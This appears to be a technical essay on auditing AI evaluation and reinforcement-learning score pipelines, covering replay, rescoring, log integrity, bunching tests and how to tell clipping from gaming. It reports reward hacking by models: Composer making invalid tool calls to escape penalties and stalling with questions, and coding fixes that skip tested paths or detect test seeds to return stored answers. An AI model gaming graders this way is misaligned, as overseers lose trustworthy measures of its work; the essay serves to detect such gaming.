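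Running statistics depend on their starting values, the order of the scores, and whether the software updates the statistics before or after it rescales the current score. Suppose the first ten scores have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2, and the next score is 12. Rescaling first gives 2.00. Updating first raises the mean to 8.36 and the standard deviation to 2.23, which gives 1.63. After a thousand scores with the same initial mean and standard deviation, the two methods differ by only 0.005 for a score of 12, so a mismatch that fades during the first steps suggests a difference in update order.

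If a run stops and resumes, the record should also show whether the statistics continued or started again.

### Rescoring saved responses

Replay begins with the raw score, so it can't reveal a fault inside the grader, but rescoring the saved responses can. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes a command that applies a scorer to an existing Inspect log. By default, the command writes a new file and keeps the old scores beside the new ones. An overwrite option deletes the old scores, which would prevent the comparison.

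In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, Stanford University's evaluation suite, and compared each response and its score with those from the official run. On a reasoning benchmark, the official responses from Pythia, an open model, were empty and scored zero. In the rerun, its responses were not empty, and their scores were low but above zero. From the averages alone, the model would have seemed slightly better in the rerun, but the saved responses showed that the official zeros came from a fault in serving the model.

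Other mismatches had different causes. On one benchmark, the dataset's rows had changed order, so the two runs had selected different questions and Batzner and colleagues couldn't compare them. On another, about 92% of the scores agreed, a rate they consider consistent with random sampling. They caution that matching records can reveal a discrepancy but not always its cause when details of how the model ran are missing.

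### Signatures and shared schemas

Machine translation had an early version of this kind of record. SacreBLEU, a scoring program from 2018, prints each score with a signature that gives the program's version and settings, such as how it treats capital letters and splits text into words. Readers can tell from two signatures whether the scores are comparable.

Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmarks for Inspect, gives each task a version such as 3-A, as described in *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*. The number goes up when a change makes new results incomparable with old ones, and the letter changes when only the interface does. A higher number means that the scoring may have changed, but readers have to look up how.

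More recent projects define a common format for results from many sources. OpenEval proposes a repository where each entry holds one test question, the responses to it and their statistics. *Every Eval Ever* defines a broader format that records the source of a result, the model, the settings and the scores. An optional second file holds individual prompts, responses and scores. By May 2026, its public database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

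The database shows how rarely people publish the settings. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each field was filled in for each of 31 source formats, then averaged across the formats. The model's name was always present, but the temperature and the token limit were present only 23% of the time. The token limit matters here because it determines which responses get cut off.

The format requires few fields, so that old results with gaps can still enter the database. This is sensible for a collection, but a valid file can lack everything needed for a replay. Each metric has fields for its range and for whether higher is better. From these, a reader could learn that a score can't exceed 100, but not whether a formula or a cap enforces the limit. A team could put its list of steps in the field for additional details, although other teams' software couldn't interpret it.

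One of their case studies shows why the steps should be recorded in a proper field. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and the formula is e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction loss. One program sets N to the number of tokens and another to the number of words. Llama-2-7b scores 5.47 with the first and 8.79 with the second, and both programs label the result perplexity. If L and both counts were logged, anyone could convert one figure into the other.

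### Storage, confidential graders and faulty logs

Scores take up much less space than responses. OpenRLHF's minimal command produces 1,024 responses per step, or about a million in 1,000 steps. At 4 bytes each, the raw scores would take up about 4 megabytes, and full provenance records of 1 kilobyte each would take up about a gigabyte. If responses averaged 10,000 tokens at 4 bytes per token, their text would take up about 41 gigabytes. A team short of space could keep every record and only a random sample of the responses.

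Better file formats reduce the space needed to store the text. The old version of verifiers stored the whole conversation so far at each turn of an agent's session, so a session of 100 turns with 1,000 tokens each would take up about 5 million tokens. The new version stores each message once, which reduces this to 100,000. UK AISI reports that removing repeated messages and improving compression made Inspect's logs about ten times smaller on typical agent benchmarks.

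Confidential graders are a more serious obstacle. A company may refuse to publish a reward model because competitors could copy it or train models to exploit it. Publishing each response with its raw score carries some of the same risk, since competitors could train an imitation on the pairs. But the replay check needs only the raw scores, the steps and the few response properties that the steps use, such as length. A company could release these without the grader or the responses. A hash of the grader would also let readers see whether it changed between two runs.

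Outsiders would still have to trust that the raw scores are genuine. An auditor with access to the grader could regrade a sample and publish only the result. When the grader is another company's model, the user may not know its exact version. Inspect saves the provider's ID for each response, so a user can at least ask the provider about a particular call.

Logs can also be wrong, and replay won't always reveal it. Suppose somebody places the logging code after a cap and leaves the cap out of the list of steps. A response with a raw score of 13.2 would then have a logged raw score of 10, no steps and a recorded score of 10. The replay would match, but a histogram of the logged raw scores would have a spike at 10, and regrading the response would return 13.2.

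People can also change a log after it is written. Inspect's history covers only edits made with the proper function, but its manual shows how to load a log, change it directly and save it. UK AISI warns that whoever wrote a log controls every field in it, and that rescoring a log can run code that the log names. People should therefore rescore only logs they trust. *Every Eval Ever* doesn't allow changes to an accepted record and handles errors through separate corrections. This protects against later edits but not against a record that was false from the start.

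The most direct check on the raw scores is to regrade a random sample of responses soon after the run, using the saved version of the grader. If the grader is deterministic and 600 independent responses all match their logged scores, the 95% upper limit on the share of wrong entries is about 0.5%. A judge that samples its replies may not reproduce its scores exactly, so the comparison has to allow for the judge's normal variation. The sample should include responses marked as failed or timed out, because the log has no raw score for them and regrading can supply one.

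## When an odd score distribution is evidence of gaming

A researcher who finds 16% of scores at exactly 10 and accuses the model of gaming relies on three premises:

1. The recorded scores have a discontinuity, such as a spike, a gap or a cliff.
2. The score path does not produce it.
3. The task does not produce it.

If all three premises are true, something probably optimized the outputs towards the threshold. The checks described so far test only the premise about the score path.

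Tasks produce discontinuities in scores for ordinary reasons. A grader that reports how many of ten tests passed can return only eleven different scores. Easy questions produce a spike of perfect scores because the model answers them correctly. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a pass mark can also turn steady progress into a sudden jump. If a model's confidence in the right answer rises by one percentage point per checkpoint, from 45% to 55%, a metric that records 1 at 50% or above and 0 below that will stay at 0 for five checkpoints and then jump to 1. The metric would still jump if confidence rose in smaller steps.

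An excess of scores at the threshold is not enough to establish gaming, because a model that learned to write better answers until they passed would produce the same excess.

Optimization can produce an odd score distribution even without training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of exploiting a grader's mistakes: changing the model's weights, selecting among its outputs and revising its prompt. A developer who rewrites a prompt until the scores pass 10, for example, could create an excess of scores at 10.

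### Bunching and the McCrary density test

Economists use the term bunching for an excess of people or firms at a threshold that affects their payoff. Taxpayers, for example, bunch at the income where a higher tax rate begins. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, distinguishes two kinds of incentive that cause this: notches, where the payoff jumps, and kinks, where only its slope changes.

A pass mark of 10 creates a notch, where an answer that scores 9.9 fails and one that scores 10 passes. Optimization moves answers from just below 10 to 10 or just above, so the histogram shows a deficit of scores just before the threshold and an excess at or just past it.

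A reward cap works like a kink because the reward rises up to the cap and then stays flat. Answers that would otherwise have scored higher can gather at the cap. They come from above it, so there is no reason to expect a deficit below it.

McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, developed a test for a jump in a distribution at a known threshold. Applied to scores, it has four steps:

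1. Sort the scores into narrow bins, with the threshold on the border between two of them.
2. Fit a line to the bin heights on each side separately, giving the most weight to the bins nearest the threshold.
3. Read off the height of each line at the threshold, f₋ from below and f₊ from above.
4. Calculate θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋ and divide it by its standard error.

The standard error is approximately

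√[ 24 / (5nh) × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋) ]

where n is the number of scores and h is the width of the window on each side. With 5,000 scores, a window of 1 point and heights of 0.10 below and 0.15 above, θ is 0.405 and its standard error is 0.126. The jump is 3.2 standard errors from zero, too large to put down to chance. The choice of h affects the result much more than the width of the bins does, and McCrary recommends looking at the plot under several choices.

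McCrary applied the test to elections to the US House of Representatives from 1900 to 1990, where nobody could control the count precisely, and found no jump at the point where the Democratic candidate wins. He did find strong evidence of manipulation in House roll-call votes, where members know one another's votes and can trade them.

The test assumes that the distribution would be smooth at the threshold without manipulation, and it works reliably only if manipulation goes in one direction. McCrary gives the example of teachers who fail some students to send them to summer school and pass others to keep them out of it. If the two groups are the same size, the test finds nothing. It can also detect a jump that doesn't harm a study, for instance if teachers give bonus points to randomly chosen students who narrowly failed.

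Clipping and rounding violate the smoothness assumption. For example, if you cap 5,000 raw scores with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 at 10, a window of 1 point and bins of 0.05 give a θ of about 2.0. That is 21 standard errors from zero, even though nobody manipulated the scores. A judge that scores in whole numbers causes a similar problem, because all its tens fall in the first bin above the threshold and the bins just below stay empty. The test is therefore useful only on raw scores from a grader with a reasonably continuous scale.

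Finding no significant jump is weak evidence too. With 500 scores instead of 5,000, the same 50% jump would be only one standard error from zero. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 tests for manipulation with data from 36 publications that compare cases on either side of a cutoff. In over 44% of the tests, the data could not rule out an upward jump of 50% or more.

### Marks that different causes leave

| Cause | Recorded scores | Raw scores | Easily confused with |
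|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Spike exactly at the bound, nothing above it | Continue past the bound | Bunching at a cap, or the top of a grading scale |
| Range filter | Sudden end or gap, no spike, fewer samples | Continue past the limit, if logged before filtering | A model that never produces such scores |
| Fallback value | Spike at a preset value, often 0 | Missing | Wrong answers with the same score |
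| Rounding | Evenly spaced spikes | Smooth only if the rounding came after grading | Bunching, if a spike falls on the threshold |
| Bunching at a pass mark | Excess just past it, deficit just before it | Same pattern | Rounding up, or people adjusting borderline scores |
| Bunching at a reward cap | Spike at the cap | Excess near the cap, few scores far above it | An ordinary cap |

A cap and bunching at a cap look identical in the recorded scores, so no statistical test on those scores alone can separate them.

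Gaming can also produce a spike away from any threshold. In the WebAssembly environment that Zarov and colleagues examined, a program that printed "error" for every input always scored 28.74. Any trick that always earns the same score will produce a similar spike, and a test for bunching at a round number would miss it.

### An illustration with probabilities

The missing deficit in a histogram can still shift the odds. The numbers here are invented. Before looking closely, a researcher considers gaming and a clip equally likely causes of a spike at 10, and rules out everything else. Gaming would leave a deficit just below the threshold 80% of the time. A clip would do so 10% of the time, by chance. The researcher finds no deficit, which has a probability of 20% under gaming and 90% under a clip, so the probability of gaming falls to

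0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 18%

If there had been a deficit, the probability would have risen to 89%.

The result depends mostly on the 80% figure, which makes sense only for a pass mark. If the threshold is a reward cap, gaming might leave a deficit no more often than a clip does, and finding none would then leave the probability of gaming at 50%. The starting probability matters too. With the 80% figure, a researcher who began 90% sure of gaming would still be 67% sure after finding no deficit.

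### The DROP scores

DROP is a benchmark that asks models to read a paragraph and then count, sort or calculate. An earlier version of the Open LLM Leaderboard included it, and the scores looked wrong within weeks. According to Hugging Face's account, *Open LLM Leaderboard*, the overwhelming majority of models scored below 10 out of 100, and only a few did about as well as their results on other benchmarks predicted. A reader could have suspected that those few had been trained on the test questions.

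One cause was how the grader normalized numbers. It converted the reference answer 10 to 10.0 and was supposed to convert the model's answer the same way. But if the model followed its 10 with a line break and more text, the conversion failed, and the grader didn't match 10 to 10.0.

The other cause was a setting that treated a full stop as the end of the answer. A model that was about to write 12.25 stopped at 12, so no model got credit for a decimal answer. The setting also penalized some of the better models. They copied the format of the prompt closely, so after answering they kept writing a plausible next question until they reached a full stop, and the extra words lowered their scores.

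Hugging Face rescored the saved answers as if each had ended at the first line break, and DROP scores then correlated with the models' other results. This was an approximation, because it couldn't restore the missing digits. A proper correction required rerunning more than half of the examples. It also required writing a new version of the evaluation code first, because the existing code followed the benchmark's official code very closely. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard instead.

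Hugging Face and its collaborators found the causes of both faults by reading the models' answers. Comparing raw with recorded scores would not have found either fault, because the raw scores were already wrong: one fault occurred while the model was writing and the other inside the grader.

### Moving the threshold

When the grader is sound, the raw scores of the samples in a spike are the best thing to check first. If the recorded tens have raw scores spread from 10 to 15, a cap produced the spike. If their raw scores all lie between 10.0 and 10.2, the cap can't fully explain the spike, because it doesn't change the raw scores the grader returned.

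The team can then test whether training pushes the raw scores towards the threshold by changing the threshold, say from 10 to 12, retraining the model with everything else unchanged, and comparing the raw scores from the two runs. Optimization towards the threshold shifts the raw scores, while clipping alone shifts only the spike in the recorded scores.

| Raw scores with the threshold at 10 | Raw scores with the threshold at 12 | Likely cause |
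|---|---|---|
| No excess at 10 | No excess at 12 | Clip |
| Excess at 10 | Excess at 12 instead | Optimization towards the threshold |
| Excess at 10 | No excess at either | Optimization, but the model can't reach 12 |
| Excess at 10 | Excess still at 10 | The task, the grader or a fixed trick that earns 10 |

Part of the prediction can be worked out without retraining. Applying a cap of 12 to the saved raw scores shows the effect of the clip alone. In the worked example, the spike at 10 would disappear and 2.3% of the scores would be exactly 12.

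The retrained model's raw scores may differ for other reasons. For example, raising a cap lets training distinguish between answers that previously tied, so scores could improve generally. The relevant result is whether the excess moves. Checking this requires several runs with different seeds, since the seed alone can change results as much as it did for Massoudi and colleagues.

If the team optimized only by selecting outputs or revising a prompt, it can repeat that step with the new threshold, which takes much less compute than retraining the model.

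Moving the threshold can show that something optimized towards it, but not whether the answers are good. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a general limit of this kind for verifiers that return 0 or 1. It compares a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some accepted answers are wrong. Training depends only on the verifier's verdicts, so the prompts, responses, verdicts and gradients have the same distribution in both, and no monitor that uses only this record can tell the two cases apart.

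A rising reward doesn't prove that the model is giving more correct answers. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of answers early in training and 80% later, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows from 10% to 40%. The reward has risen by 20 points, but the share of correct answers has fallen from 54% to 48%.

The proof assumes that the verifier is fixed and never rejects a correct answer, and that correctness is known only through its verdicts. A person who reads a response and works out that it is wrong adds information from outside the record, so the result is an argument for such audits. In experiments, Moya and colleagues used correctness labels for some of the responses to correct the training, which reduced accepted errors and increased correctness.

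### Three hard cases

**A cap removes the incentive to exceed it.** With a cap at 10, raw scores of 10 and 14 earn the same reward, so the cap alone gives a policy no reason to prefer the 10. But suppose better answers are longer and the software subtracts a length penalty after the cap. A long answer with a raw score of 14 might then end up at 9.5, while a short one with a raw score of 10 stays at 10. Training then favours the short answer, and the raw scores gather near 10.

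The score path caused this excess indirectly, through the incentive it created, so a discontinuity in raw scores doesn't rule out the software as a cause. Moving the cap would move the excess, which shows that the excess results from optimization. That optimization isn't necessarily gaming, because an answer with a raw score of 10 may deserve that score.

A policy can gain by making the grader fail if a grading failure scores higher than a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a grading failure 0. An honest attempt with probability p of success has an expected score of 2p − 1, which is below 0 whenever p is below 50%. In those cases the policy does better by making the grader fail, and it might learn to write expressions that take too long to check.

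A filter created the same incentive in practice when Cursor trained its coding model, Composer, on interactions with users. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the training software originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

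Composer later learned another way to avoid penalties. Part of its reward depended on the code it edited, so it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The team noticed the editing rate falling and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues give no figures for the broken calls, so their account is good evidence that a policy can exploit a filter, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

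Documenting a fallback doesn't remove the incentive. *InferenceBench* (2026) gives AI agents two hours to make a language model run as fast as possible on one graphics card, and scores them by the speed-up over a simple baseline. A failed run scores exactly 1.00×, the same as the baseline. This happened in 63 of 180 runs. In ten of the 60 combinations of agent and scenario, the average was 1.00× with no variation between runs.

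In one scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.77×. The reported mean and standard error are consistent with two failed runs scored at 1.00× and one working server scored at about 0.31×. A slow server that worked therefore seems to have scored lower than one that didn't work. Nothing in the results suggests that an agent exploited this, but an agent that expected to finish below the baseline would have had a reason to break its own server.

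To find out whether a policy is exploiting a fallback score, a team can change that score from 0 to −1 and retrain. Deliberate failures should become rarer, while faults in the grading hardware would continue at the same rate. A rising failure rate during training is a useful warning but weaker evidence, because answers may be getting longer and slower to grade.

A cap and gaming can together produce a spike in the recorded scores, so finding a cap doesn't rule out gaming. The reward model that Zheng and colleagues studied gave abnormally high scores to responses that people didn't judge to be better. A cap would have turned that tail of high scores into a spike. The cap would explain the spike, and gaming would explain why so many raw scores reached the cap.

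### Direct evidence from the answers

When scores are only 0 or 1, gaming may not make the score distribution look unusual, because a wrong answer that passes gets the same 1 as a right one, so evidence of gaming has to come from the answers themselves.

Rajan examined the training data of an open coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B, in which every solution had passed its task's tests. Rajan ran 873 of these solutions alongside the correct fix for the same bug, and 169 (19.4%) behaved differently on an input that the bug report described. A language model reviewed the 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873. That figure ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on which model reviews are counted. No person labelled these cases, so the 6.9% is less certain than the 19.4%, which comes from running the code but includes harmless differences such as formatting.

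Some of the wrong fixes are almost certainly gaming. One skipped the exact path that the test checked. Another detected the test's random seeds and returned answers from a stored table.

Rajan also tried a statistical approach, with much less success. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, models passed the tasks that the stronger attacker could exploit 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. This gap is weak evidence of widespread exploitation, because the attacker could exploit nearly every task it could pass at all, and most of the gap disappeared in a comparison with other passable tasks. The remaining effect was modest, and detecting it took three runs of the attacker.

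Wrong answers that earn a reward don't prove that training taught the model to exploit the grader. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether it had by changing the grader and retraining, which follows the same logic as moving a threshold. One set of runs based rewards on the original tests of MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. The other used a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Both used the same model, 250 training tasks, five seeds and 400 training steps. Zhang chose the main comparison and the criterion for judging it before collecting the data.

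The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the runs with the larger test set, but finished only 0.20 points behind them on held-out tasks. The 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points. The extra reward didn't reflect greater ability, but optimizing for it hadn't noticeably damaged the model either.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 answers that had passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. Of these, 47.57% were wrong. The others had failed for reasons such as faulty additional tests or time limits.

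The wrong answers don't look like learned exploits. The share of rewarded answers that failed the additional tests, rightly or wrongly, was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. Untrained versions of the models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, whereas a learned trick would probably have appeared repeatedly. Zhang concludes that the tests were selecting errors the model already made.

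By that account, the weak tests raised the recorded score and the models did little to exploit them. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the training was short, so the result is weak evidence about larger models. The study also couldn't reliably detect a loss of ability between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

### "It was the pipeline" as an excuse

A developer accused of gaming could always blame the software, so that explanation needs evidence too. It is easy to test because a software step has exact effects. The developer should name the step and its settings, apply it to the raw scores and reproduce the discontinuity.

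To explain a spike, a cap has to account for its size as well as its position. If 16% of recorded scores are exactly 10 but only 5% of raw scores were 10 or higher, the cap leaves 11 percentage points unexplained.

If nobody kept the raw scores, regrading the saved responses may recover them. If that is impossible, the cause remains unknown, and the missing scores don't show that the software was responsible. Because the developer chose what to log, it shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is missing.

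Even after confirming that a software step caused the odd distribution, the developer should check whether the model's behaviour changed in a way that made the step apply more often. In the case of the broken tool calls, the filter did remove the samples, but the model had learned to trigger it.

### Errors in the audit

People who allege gaming need to check their own software just as carefully. The first version of Rajan's audit reported that 28.6% of the tasks accepted a wrong fix. A later check found that three of the 14 tasks it had counted accepted only the correct fix, which lowered the rate to 22.4%. Two other faults raised no error message. One script read examples from a file that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of its 20 examples were not the ones Rajan had verified. Another script applied whatever parts of a patch would fit, discarded the rest and ran the tests anyway.

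Zhang's figure fell from 68.84% to 47.57% as the audit found more cases in which the additional tests, or something else besides the model, were at fault. Two checks of the labelling method had failed before the main experiment, and Zhang published both failures.

*Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested whether five safety benchmarks responded properly to changes in their questions. On one benchmark, the original parser could read only 44% of a Qwen model's answers and counted the other 56% as incorrect. Changing the format of the questions changed how many answers the parser could read, so part of the apparent effect on the model came from the parser.

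While fixing a different fault, they switched another benchmark to a scorer that compared the probabilities of two words. The scorer looked only at the model's 50 most likely next words, and on most questions neither word was among them, so it defaulted to the more common label. As a result, rewording or reformatting the questions appeared to have exactly zero effect, which could easily be mistaken for a sign that the model was very stable. They discovered the fault only when they inspected the probabilities behind the scores.

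This was one case study with two models, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often. Li and colleagues recommend that every audit publish a history of its own faults. Each entry would record how the auditors found the fault, whether a repair had introduced it, what the wrong result looked like to a reader, and how much the correction changed that result.
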